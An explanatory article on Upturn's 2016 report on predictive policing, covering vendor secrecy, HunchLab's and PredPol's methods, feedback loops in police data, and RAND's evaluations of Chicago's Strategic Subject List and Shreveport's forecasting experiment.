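# "Stuck in a Pattern": Upturn's 2016 report on predictive policing and civil rights

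## What the report surveyed and what it found

*Stuck in a Pattern: Early Evidence on "Predictive Policing" and Civil Rights* is a report on the software that American police departments use to forecast crime. David Robinson and Logan Koepke wrote it for Upturn, a technology policy group in Washington, D.C., which released it on 31 August 2016. They wanted to know how many of the country's large police forces had adopted such software, and what evidence existed on how it worked and whether it was effective.

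Robinson, the lead author, had co-founded and led Upturn, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *David G. Robinson* describes as an NGO that partners with civil rights organizations. Upturn helped draft the statement of concern that 17 advocacy groups issued on the day of the report's release, as Robinson disclosed in a summary that Upturn published the same day. He joined OpenAI in May 2023, according to The Org's *David Robinson*. He led transparency work on its safety team until he quit in 2026, saying that the company was not taking enough care, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

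### What counts as predictive policing

The term "predictive policing" has no standard definition. The report opens by calling it a marketing term, according to *Predictive Policing* (2016), a critique by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that campaigns against police surveillance. Upturn's staff took a working definition from another *Predictive Policing*, a 2013 study by the research organization RAND with funding from the research arm of the US Justice Department. They quoted it in *Predictive Policing Systems*, a separate online inventory of products that accompanies the report. RAND defines predictive policing as the use of analytical techniques, mainly quantitative ones, "to identify likely targets for police intervention" and to prevent crimes or solve old ones "by making statistical predictions".

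That is broad enough to include methods for matching a likely offender to a crime that has already happened, which is closer to detective work than to forecasting. Upturn was concerned with a narrower group of products, which use data and software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it.

A place-based system forecasts where and when crime will occur, usually by marking boxes on a map for officers to patrol. PredPol, used in Los Angeles, is the best-known example. A person-based system scores or ranks people by their predicted involvement in crime, as offenders or victims. The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, also called the heat list, ranked people by their predicted involvement in shootings. Person-based tools drew a good deal of public interest, but Upturn found that most systems in the field were place-based. Errors in person-based systems mislabel identifiable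 individuals, rather than sending patrols to the wrong block as place-based errors do.

### A search of the public record

Robinson and Koepke surveyed the 50 largest police departments in the United States, along with selected others that had considered the technology. At least 20 of the 50 had used a predictive policing system, and at least 11 more were actively exploring one, according to Upturn's page for the report. They also identified 10 companies selling such tools, according to StateScoop's news story on the release, *As 'predictive policing' data tools spread nationwide*. Most of the 10 relied on historical crime data, and others added geographic data or social media posts.

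Upturn arrived at these numbers largely by reading. StateScoop reported that it worked with vendors and criminal justice researchers and reviewed public police contracts. The inventory drew on vendors' brochures and webinars, scholarly papers, police trade magazines, news stories, agreements between vendors and cities, and documents released through freedom-of-information requests. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition found a similar mix in the report's references, including investigative news stories, Justice Department publications, and city council minutes from Fresno and Bellingham. It objected that Upturn had consulted police sources and hardly involved the communities under patrol. The objection has some force as a point about method. The documents contained little about what officers did when they arrived, which residents could have described even if they could not have explained an algorithm.

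Upturn's staff acknowledged that a search of this kind will miss things. They had earlier graded large departments on their policies for body-worn cameras, which was easier because the public can see a camera on an officer's uniform and every officer needs training to use one. A forecasting tool may be just a new program on a crime analyst's computer at headquarters. It can change where patrols go without the officers knowing, and a department can add it, drop it or try two products at once with little outward sign. Upturn concluded that the public did not know about much of the adoption and testing.

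The inventory in *Stuck in a Pattern* lists New York as a pilot site for HunchLab, a system made by Azavea, but the public record at the time gave only a partial picture of how the country's largest police force was working with vendors. Between January 2015 and June 2016, the department was in extensive contact with Azavea and two other vendors, PredPol and Keystats. From April to June 2016, it ran a trial to compare the accuracy of their software. These details come from the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Third Party Vendors* (2021). The Brennan Center, a legal institute, had to sue for the records in December 2016, and the department began to hand them over in November 2018, more than two years after *Stuck in a Pattern* came out.

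The figure of 20 is a minimum, as the words "at least" indicate. It counts departments that "have used" a system, so it doesn't show how heavily they used it or whether they still did in August 2016. It also excludes smaller forces, such as the police of Peoria, Arizona, and of New Castle County, Delaware, which were HunchLab customers but are well outside the top 50.

Deciding which companies counted as vendors was also difficult. IBM and Microsoft had each adapted general data-analysis products for predictive policing, and Microsoft promoted this use in a 2015 webinar although it had no dedicated product for it. Two established suppliers of police technology had entered the market through acquisitions. Motorola bought a small firm called PublicEngines, and Lexis Risk Solutions bought Bair Analytics. A department could therefore get forecasting software from a supplier it already used. A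 few systems, including PredPol and the Chicago list, originated in academic research, but Upturn found that private companies had created most of the rest with little if any academic input.

### Seven questions, mostly unanswered

The report's best-documented finding is how little outsiders could learn about these products. In the inventory Upturn's staff put the same basic questions to each system:

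1. What does it try to predict?
2. Which data does it draw on?
3. What approach does it take to making predictions?
4. How accurate is it, and how does anyone define and measure that accuracy?
5. How does it analyze the data?
6. Which departments have it?
7. What do those departments do with the predictions?

On the first question, many vendors said they forecast a type of crime at a certain place and time, but few gave the full list of crimes they covered, so a reader could not tell, for instance, whether it included drug crimes. On the second, many said they used a department's historical crime data, but almost none said which data. This gap is serious because calls for service mostly record what victims and witnesses report to the police, while drug arrests depend much more on where officers were and whom they chose to stop. Forecasts based on calls could therefore point to different parts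 of a city than forecasts based on arrests. The arrest-based forecasts are also far more exposed to the feedback loop, in which police records influence where officers patrol and those patrols influence what is recorded next.

Upturn's staff encountered many claims about accuracy, and their usual reaction was to ask "compared to what?" One vendor advertised that it could predict "more than twice as much crime in every city" it had examined, without naming the baseline. Suppose a tool marks 5 percent of a city's area, and 10 percent of the next day's crimes happen there. That is twice the share expected from marking the same amount of area at random. But crime clusters, so an analyst with a map of last year's burglaries might reach 10 percent or better without new software. Only the comparison with the analyst would help a police chief decide whether to buy the tool, though both are accurate.

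Upturn wrote that vendors hid the information an outsider would need to assess their tools and required their customers to hide it too. In his summary for Upturn, Robinson said vendors routinely treated the tools' inner workings as a trade secret "even from the departments themselves". If so, a department could be sending officers out based on a calculation that nobody there could check.

### HunchLab, a vendor that explained itself

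HunchLab was the exception because its vendor, the Philadelphia startup Azavea, had published more white papers and webinars on how its system worked than any other vendor in the inventory. Upturn could use them to reconstruct nearly the whole method.

The system divides a city into square cells, 500 feet on a side. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a Justice Department page on a field trial of the software, gives the same dimensions. Lincoln, Nebraska, which covers 90 square miles, has about 12,000 cells, and three years of records span about 26,000 hours. That makes 312 million combinations of cell and hour, and for each one the police data show whether a given type of crime occurred.

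Azavea required only police district boundaries and a list of crimes and calls for service, with their locations and classifications. It could also use the locations of bars and bus stops, census figures on vacant housing, terrain, weather and school schedules. The company's own literature said it went beyond crime records because "variables based solely upon crime data become skewed as predictions are used operationally", acknowledging the problem that worried Upturn and the civil rights groups.

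The forecasts come from a technique called gradient boosting. The software takes a random sample of the past examples and builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that separates the cells and hours with a crime from those without. An early rule might be that a cell with no such crime in the past year will probably have none today. The software then builds a second tree from another random sample to predict the first tree's error. If the first tree estimates a 2 percent risk for a group of cells and the rate in the records is 5 percent, the second tree is trained, roughly speaking, to add the missing 3 points. A third tree is trained on the error that remains, and the process repeats for hundreds of rounds, until the model contains tens of thousands of rules.

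A model with enough trees can fit its past examples almost perfectly and still forecast badly, because it has fitted chance patterns in them. HunchLab guards against this by dividing the sample into four parts, building the trees on three and testing the forecasts on the fourth at each number of trees. In the example Upturn reproduced, the fit to the data used to build the trees kept improving up to 250 trees, but forecasts for the remaining data were best at around 125. The final model uses the number of trees that gave the best forecasts. Another statistical step converts its probabilities into expected crime counts and corrects small biases, such as a tendency to forecast too much crime on Thursdays.

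The software first sets aside the most recent 28 days of data. Each candidate model then forecasts those 28 days, as do six simple baselines that imitate what a human analyst might do. If no model beats the baselines, Azavea takes it as a sign that something has gone wrong, perhaps in the data. Otherwise, the software rebuilds the best model with the 28 days included, and the police receive that version. Azavea and the police department also set a weight for each type of crime by agreement rather than from data, considering how important it is to prevent that crime and how much of it patrol cars can prevent.

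In principle, the six baselines are a proper answer to "compared to what?" Yet Upturn could find no internal or external study of HunchLab's accuracy, and no police department claiming that it had reduced crime, though research was under way in several cities. The held-back month tests the forecasts against later police records, so it misses any crime that never entered those records. On the seventh question, Upturn's staff admitted that they were "not positive" how departments used the system. Azavea could explain its mathematics, but it was up to the police to disclose how sergeants used the map.

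### Chicago's policy and the overall judgement

Police departments disclosed very little. Robinson wrote for Upturn that, in the report's search for public information, Chicago was the only place with any policy governing the use of predictive policing. StateScoop reported more narrowly that Chicago was the only city studied that had publicly posted one. The narrower wording is safer because a search of public sources cannot rule out an internal order in another city. Even if one existed, residents could not hold a department to rules they had never seen. Only a few cities had held a meaningful public debate about the tools.

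"Stuck in a Pattern" is more restrained in its overall judgement than the coalition's rhetoric on the day of its release. According to Robinson's summary for Upturn, he and Koepke found little evidence that existing products did what vendors promised, and "significant reason to fear" that the systems might reinforce discriminatory policing. They wrote that the tools "may not" make people safer, because the two independent evaluations they knew of, both by RAND, had found no benefit. One of their claims is stronger than the evidence for it. Robinson reported that police consistently responded to the forecasts with more citations and arrests rather than gentler tactics, but the same summary lists day-to-day use among the things that remained unclear. The pattern may well have been real, but it was based on the cases that had reached the public record.

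Robinson and Koepke believed that data could improve policing, and wanted departments to track every use of coercive authority and to survey crime victims about the officers they had dealt with. In *Predictive Policing Isn’t About the Future*, an article for Slate, Koepke hoped that vendors would find less biased data and rely less on enforcement as the measure of success. Robinson's example of a good use was in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, where the police worked with University of Chicago researchers to predict which officers were likely to have an "adverse interaction" with the public over the next two years, and offered those officers counseling. He told StateScoop that such uses differed in the intervention that followed a prediction. A person wrongly flagged for help is offered services they don't need, whereas an error in the predictive policing systems then in use could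 lead to an arrest. He thought the odds of departments changing course were "pretty long".

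## PredPol and the feedback loop in police data

Academics at UCLA and Santa Clara University developed PredPol with the Los Angeles and Santa Cruz police. According to Upturn's inventory, almost 60 departments used it by 2015. Unlike most of their competitors, PredPol's founders had published their basic method in a statistics journal, so outside researchers could run it on real police records.

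### From past crimes to a ranked list

The software divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and estimates how often crime occurs in each one, using only the type, place and time of past crimes. Every box has a background rate, which is high if the police recorded many crimes there over the past year. After a new crime the estimate jumps, then gradually falls back toward the background rate if no others follow. The founders borrowed this idea from seismology, where models of the same form describe how an earthquake sets off aftershocks.

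Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), gave the formula for the expected rate of crime in a box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over the earlier crimes in the box, which happened at times tᵢ. Each crime initially adds θω to the rate, and ω sets how quickly that increase fades. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off. Suppose the background rate is 0.02 crimes a day, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary raises the rate to 0.03, and a week later the rate has fallen to about 0.025.

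Nobody can observe which crimes set off others, so the software estimates this. It starts with a guess at the three numbers and calculates the probability that each crime was an aftershock of an earlier one rather than part of the background. It then uses those probabilities to revise the three numbers, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. In the Los Angeles trial, it did this at 4 a.m. every day with the previous 365 days of records, then ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on a map. Officers were to visit those boxes when they had time between calls.

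The company's marketing emphasized aftershocks, but the forecasts seem to depend mostly on the background rate. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62 percent were still there a month later. Benbouzid (2016), in *Who Benefits from the Crime?*, asked David Marsan, a French seismologist whose research had influenced PredPol, to try the method on burglaries in Chicago. Marsan found that aftershocks accounted for only 1.7 percent of later burglaries, and he doubted that the method could beat a simple map of past crime. His test covered one type of crime in one city and used his own code rather than PredPol's. But if the forecast is mainly a summary of last year's records, it will reproduce any lasting error in them.

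### "Twice as accurate"

PredPol advertised predictions "twice as accurate as those made through existing best practices". Upturn traced the claim to the 2015 study. Two of its authors, George Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded the company, and they and three of their co-authors held stock in it.

The study compared the software with professional crime analysts. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the software and an analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided each day whose map officers would carry. Mohler and colleagues scored each method only on the 117 days when officers carried the other map, so that patrols would not prevent the crimes the method had forecast. The software's boxes contained 46 of 986 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles (4.7 percent), while the analyst's contained 20 of 933 (2.1 percent). The software's advantage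 was smaller in two districts of Kent, England, where its rates were 1.4 and 1.7 times the analysts'.

The "twice as accurate" claim is arithmetically fair, but more than 95 percent of the crimes in Southwest happened outside the software's boxes. The boxes covered just over 1 percent of the division, and random ones would have contained about 1 percent of the crime. The analyst was also a fairly weak baseline. A map that simply counted the last seven days' crimes would have predicted 2.9 percent, which makes the software about 1.6 times as accurate as that map. For maps covering longer periods, the authors cited earlier studies of robbery and homicide in which statistical models had also been more accurate.

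They also reported a reduction in crime. Over 510 test days in three divisions, between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a map made by either the software or the analysts, without knowing that there were two kinds. On the software's days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime, which they converted to a 7.4 percent reduction at the average level of patrol. The relationship on the analysts' days was not statistically significant.

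This evidence is weaker than the word "randomized" suggests, because the trial randomized which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had spare time during their shifts, and they had less of it on days with many crimes. That could produce the same pattern even if the patrols deterred no crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later conceded that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software had reduced crime more than the analysts had.

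### What police records measure

Robinson and Koepke worried more about the records that PredPol and analysts both relied on than about whether PredPol could outperform an analyst. Robinson wrote in *Predictive Policing Is Happening Now*, his summary for Upturn, that police statistics directly record how officers respond to crime but are only indirect evidence of how much crime there is. A forecast based on them predicts which crimes the police will detect. He added that if officers respond to the forecast with more enforcement, that "worsens the data problem".

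The feedback loop gets worse as more of the data comes from crime that officers discover on patrol, because that crime enters the records only when an officer is there to see it.

Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but past patrols concentrated on the first, so the records show 60 crimes there and 40 in the second. The police now divide their patrols in proportion to the records, and add only the crimes that patrols discover. Because the true rates are equal, officers find crime in proportion to the time they spend looking. Of the next ten entries, on average six come from the first neighborhood and four from the second. The totals become 66 and 44, so the first neighborhood still has 60 percent of the recorded crime. The added data make the difference look better established, but the error is just as large. If the police instead sent every patrol to the neighborhood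 with the most recorded crime, all ten entries would come from the first neighborhood, and its share would rise to about 64 percent.

### When the loop runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model the feedback loop's long-run behavior. Red and black balls stand for the recorded crimes in two neighborhoods. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send an officer to the neighborhood of that color. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

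With equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. From a start of 60 and 40, the first neighborhood's final share averages 60 percent and usually lies between 50 and 70, with no tendency to move toward the correct 50. The loop can also arise without biased records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues generated completely random crime histories and still got biased feedback loops from current algorithms.

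A runaway occurs when the true rates differ. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to the first neighborhood and 11 percent of visits to the second. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52 percent of their time in the second. In the urn model they end up spending all of it there, even though the second neighborhood has only slightly more crime. It gains slightly more balls per visit, which leads to more visits and so more balls, and nothing in the model offsets this. The starting records affect only how long the process takes, and with rates this close it would take a very long time.

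Reported crime weakens the loop because calls come in even from neighborhoods that officers never visit. But the loop persists because crime discovered on patrol still adds extra entries wherever officers go. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for each neighborhood's final share of patrols. If the two sources have equal weight and both match the true crime rates, the second neighborhood gets 53.6 percent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4. If its crime rate were 20 percent rather than 11, it would get 73 percent instead of 67. These errors are worth correcting, but they are much smaller than those of a runaway loop.

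The correction is to give patrol-discovered crimes less weight in places where officers were more likely to be. If 60 percent of patrols go to the first neighborhood, the police keep a random 40 percent of the crimes they discover there and 60 percent of those in the second. In the example of 60 and 40, the two neighborhoods then contribute equally to the new entries, since 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6, and the records drift toward an even split. A department could do this before sending its data to the vendor, without access to the vendor's code.

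Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol's published method with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, simulating a year of patrols 300 times. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely without settling at the true ratio, and they remained vulnerable to the feedback loop even when the data included reported crime. The corrected forecasts fluctuated around the true ratio. The correction requires a department to know which recorded crimes its own patrols discovered. It also assumes that both reports and discoveries track the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues warned that it might fail where they don't.

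### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac (2016), whose article *To predict and serve?* appeared about six weeks after Upturn's report. They chose drug crime because health surveys estimate drug use without depending on the police. They estimated the number of drug users in each part of Oakland by applying a national survey to a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

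Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's method on the police department's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in both groups. To test for feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places the software was already targeting. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows how feedback can arise but doesn't measure how strong it is in any real city.

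Some readers objected that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests and did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She wrote that the Oakland records were crime reports and included incidents that had not led to an arrest. She said she had used drug crime to demonstrate a general problem with unadjusted police records, not to single out PredPol.

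The objection about drug crime was only partly right, since the software could forecast it. Upturn's inventory lists drug crime among the software's targets, along with burglary, theft, auto theft, robbery, assault and battery. The founders' Los Angeles trial covered only burglary and vehicle crime. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, later told The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, that the company advised departments against including drug offenses but left the decision to them. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions.

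### Reported crime and the race of people arrested

The company's defense was stronger for property crime. It emphasized that the software used no data on race, and Brantingham and colleagues argued that if the inputs are crimes the public reports, any feedback loop leads officers toward places where residents are calling for help. Relying on public reports does remove most of the patrol-discovered crimes that a runaway feedback loop depends on.

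But reporting is uneven too, so the forecast partly reflects who calls the police. Benbouzid worried that victims who expect nothing from the police won't call them, and that their neighborhoods would then get fewer patrols. Federal figures cited in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) suggest a skew the other way, with Black, Latino and lower-income victims more likely to report a crime than white and wealthier ones.

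The direction of the loop also depends on the type of crime. In *Algorithmic Policing* (2021), Jabri, an economist at Duke University, studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people where, in November 2019, the police added burglary to the crimes used to produce their daytime PredPol maps. The boxes on the maps changed, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had received with similar ones that they would have received without the change. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and there were signs that recorded traffic incidents rose. A patrol can therefore push a box down the ranking by lowering its count of serious crimes, or push it up by raising its count of offenses that officers record at their discretion.

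Jabri's result, which Robinson and Koepke did not have in 2016, is evidence that PredPol improves safety. She also found that patrols in the boxes reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime, with no comparable reduction for Black people, and may have increased arrests of Black people in traffic incidents.

The founders had reached a more favorable conclusion about arrests from their Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and colleagues compared the people arrested on days when police had the software's map with those arrested on days when they had an analyst's. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes marked on the maps. Total arrests in the divisions were unchanged or slightly lower with the software. The software's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but they also had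 more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the software in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

Because the map used each day was chosen at random, this is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps made no large difference to the racial mix of arrests. It does not show that the arrests were fair, since the result would be the same if both sets of maps led to equally biased arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. Days with the software's maps were mixed with days with the analysts' maps, and both sets of maps drew on the same records, so a distortion that built up over the months would have affected both. The researchers limited their conclusion to forecasts from reported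 burglary and vehicle crime, and wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department used arrests or discretionary offenses instead.

### Where 5.9 million predictions fell

Until 2021 no independent researcher had examined the forecasts that PredPol sent to police departments around the country. Then Gizmodo found them on an unsecured server, through a page on the Los Angeles police website. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), reported with Gizmodo, analyzed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. It matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

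In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of white residents. The relationship was widespread but weak. The median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of the population was 0.16, and for the white share it was −0.26. A few places received a very large number of predictions. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in less than two years, though the company said that the police there had mistakenly set up too many shifts.

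MacDonald told The Markup that the software had no demographic information and that people in the targeted areas were reporting more crime. The reporters could not test the second claim because they had no independent measure of crime. But a 2018 study led by one of the company's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. His team also devised a version that reduced the disparity but made somewhat less accurate forecasts. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. If patrols prevent crime, as Jabri found, that loss would matter. The decision is harder to reconcile with the company's 2020 marketing, which promised "less bias, more transparency, and more accountability",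 as The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020) reported.

The Markup's reporters could not determine what officers did with the predictions, because nearly every department refused to release the data. In 11 departments that provided arrest records, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. The reporters documented that forecasts concentrated on poorer, Black and Latino neighborhoods, but they did not document the extra patrols and new records that would complete a feedback loop.

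### Plainfield and the end of Geolitica

Only the police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough data on patrols for reporters to check the predictions against later crimes. They excluded the 129 predictions whose locations officers had visited, leaving 23,631 from February to December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in that place during the shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. The Markup found that fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, were correct. For burglary, 0.1 percent were correct.

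The Plainfield figure is the share of predictions that were followed by a crime, so it isn't comparable to the 4.7 percent from Los Angeles, which is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. By the Plainfield measure, the software scored about 1 percent in Los Angeles, with 46 crimes in 4,680 boxes. Plainfield also received around 80 predictions a day and never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most predictions would have been wrong even with perfect foresight. The reporters gave no score for random boxes or for an analyst's choices, which leaves Upturn's question of "compared to what?" unanswered. Still, an officer who followed the map would almost never have come across the crime it predicted. Captain David Guarino said his department had hardly used the software, which was listed in its contract at $20,500 for the first year.

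When The Markup published the Plainfield results in 2023, PredPol was preparing to close at the end of the year. It had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and begun selling broader software for managing patrols. Of the 13 departments that answered reporters' questions for the 2021 investigation, 11 had already stopped using its forecasts. SoundThinking, the police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own platform. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab from Azavea in 2018, but it told The Markup that it had not purchased any of Geolitica's crime prediction technology.

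## Chicago and Shreveport: did the forecasts reduce crime?

The two RAND evaluations behind Robinson and Koepke's doubts about safety examined a person-based system in Chicago and a place-based system in Shreveport, Louisiana.

### The Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police developed the list with the Illinois Institute of Technology, drawing on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos into how gun violence follows social ties. *Predictions put into practice*, RAND's evaluation (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), reports that the first version had only two inputs. One was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of victims who had been arrested with someone arrested with the subject. The model added up these links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which each extra link raised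 the risk by more than the last. For people with many links, the curve produced implausible figures, thousands of times the risk of the general public, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

Upturn found a longer set of inputs, reported from a police chiefs' event in 2014:

- times the person had been shot, and times he or she had been a victim of aggravated assault or battery
- arrests alongside someone previously involved in a shooting
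- age at the most recent arrest
- past weapons charges, drug arrests and arrests for violent offenses
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's criminal activity was rising or falling

Upturn's source attributed these variables to an initial version, but that conflicts with RAND's account, so they may belong to a later revision. The police told the New York Times in 2016 that there were ten variables but would not name them all. Some of the known ones, such as drug arrests and gang affiliation, depend heavily on whom officers choose to stop.

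The first list, issued in March 2013, had 426 names, and by May 2016 the list had grown to about 1,400. Its best-known use was the "custom notification", a home visit by police officers, social workers and community leaders. The police warned the person that the department had taken notice of him or her, and the social workers offered drug treatment, housing and job training. Over three years, these teams visited more than 1,300 people.

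Such visits were rare in the pilot that RAND studied. Only one of the 22 police districts made them, and the visits reached less than 5 percent of the people on the list. Other commanders received the names with little guidance on how to use them, and most districts just told officers to make contact with the people listed. The researchers conducted 43 interviews and watched 48 presentations at the department's crime-statistics meetings. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list.

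### Listed people and their near matches

The police refused to choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim. Some people left off the list had risk scores as high as those on it, because the police set a quota for each district and used their own judgement to choose among high scorers.

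The researchers estimated each person's probability of being listed, p, from age, race, arrests, police contacts and risk score. They gave each unlisted person a weight of p/(1 − p), so someone with an 80 percent probability counted as four people and someone with a 20 percent probability counted as a quarter of a person. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people, but its average risk score was lower, at 209, compared with 269 for the listed people. The researchers adjusted for that difference when they compared the two groups' outcomes over the following year.

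| Outcome within a year | Likelihood relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it came from very few cases (nine listed people and five in the matched group). Citywide homicides fell by about four a month after the list appeared. But the researchers found similar falls when they pretended the list had started in any of the six preceding months, so they attributed the drop to an existing trend.

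Officers were also about 50 percent more likely to record a contact with people on the list, but that extra contact explained almost none of the increase in shooting arrests. The police's explanation was that they looked for suspects on the list after a shooting, although the model behind it was built to predict who would be killed. The researchers suggested that this may have helped police catch the right people, but the study can't confirm it because it counted arrests rather than convictions.

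### Bad predictions or bad use?

There are at least two possible reasons shootings did not fall. Officers may have done nothing useful for the people on the list, who would then have been shot as often as similar people not on it, even if the list had named exactly the right people. Or the list may have named people at little risk, so that even an excellent program would have had few shootings to prevent. Saunders and colleagues measured the combined effect of the predictions and the police response, and did not set out to test the model's validity.

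The researchers found weaknesses in both the forecast and the police response. Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered within a year, a rate more than 200 times that of residents without a criminal record but only about twice that of other people linked to homicide victims. The city had 405 homicide victims, so saving all three would have reduced the total by less than 1 percent. The researchers also questioned whether telling officers to make contact with people on the list amounted to a prevention strategy at all. The model's developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a much better forecast, but it is not evidence that the police could prevent the violence.

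Statewatch (2016), a British civil liberties group, circulated a summary that went further than the study, concluding that predictive policing "predicts the police, not the crime". The shooting arrests give that claim some support, but the murder rate among listed people does not, because police record a homicide whether or not they were watching the victim.

### Almost 400,000 people

The list that RAND evaluated was far smaller than the group Chicago later scored. Upturn found almost 400,000 people in the data the city released, and almost 290,000 of them, nearly three-quarters, had scores that the police said would lead to more scrutiny. A department cannot send a social worker to that many homes, and a warning that applies to so many people does little to help officers decide whom to visit.

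Upturn also found that age was the most important factor in a person's score. Age is a reasonable predictor, because offending falls sharply as people get older. But a score that depends mainly on age does more to separate young people from older ones than to identify the few likely to be involved in a shooting. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the case of Robert McDaniel, a man with a short criminal record whom the police visited and warned because of the algorithm.

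The police stopped using the list in November 2019, as the Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’* (2020) reported. Two months later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), which covered the list and its successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. Together, the two had received $3.8 million in federal grants. The office's announcement, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models*, listed unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls among its concerns. According to R Street, the office also objected to the program attaching consequences to arrests that had never led to a conviction.

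R Street credits the inspector general's criticism with ending the program. The published advisory cannot have done so, because it was about the police department's "former" models, though the office may have raised its concerns earlier. The ACLU of Illinois pointed to years of public criticism and a study showing that the models were ineffective, and argued that the police should never have used them.

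### Shreveport's randomized experiment

Shreveport's police built their own forecasting model, and the same three researchers evaluated it for RAND in 2014. The model divided the city into cells 400 feet on a side and estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each over the next month. Three of its seven inputs were property crime in the past six months, in the past 14 days, and in the same month of the previous year. The other four were vandalism, juvenile arrests, 911 calls about disorder, and the presence of residents on probation or parole. The map showed cells with a predicted chance of 40 to 60 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red.

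When the police checked the model against the second half of 2011, the colored cells contained 48 percent of property crimes. A crime occurred in only 25 percent of red cells in a given month, so the model identified riskier places but greatly overestimated their risk.

The department chose six of its 13 districts for the experiment, four with high crime and two with moderate crime, and randomly assigned half of each group to use the forecasts. The trial lasted 29 weeks, from June to December 2012. Officers in all six districts worked overtime on extra patrols against property crime. The districts with forecasts sent these patrols to the forecast cells, and the other three sent them to clusters of recent crimes on an ordinary map. Because all six districts had extra patrols, the experiment tested whether a forecast was better than a conventional hot spot map, not whether extra patrols reduced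 crime.

The analysts delivered the forecasts as planned, but the police response was inconsistent. Commanders were supposed to agree on a common strategy at monthly meetings, but these never took place. In two districts under one command, pairs of officers who were exempt from ordinary calls stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local burglaries and thefts. In the third, officers patrolled alone, answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime in the three districts fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the summer to about 400 from September onward, as staff fell ill, went on leave or lost interest. Officers who received new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were.

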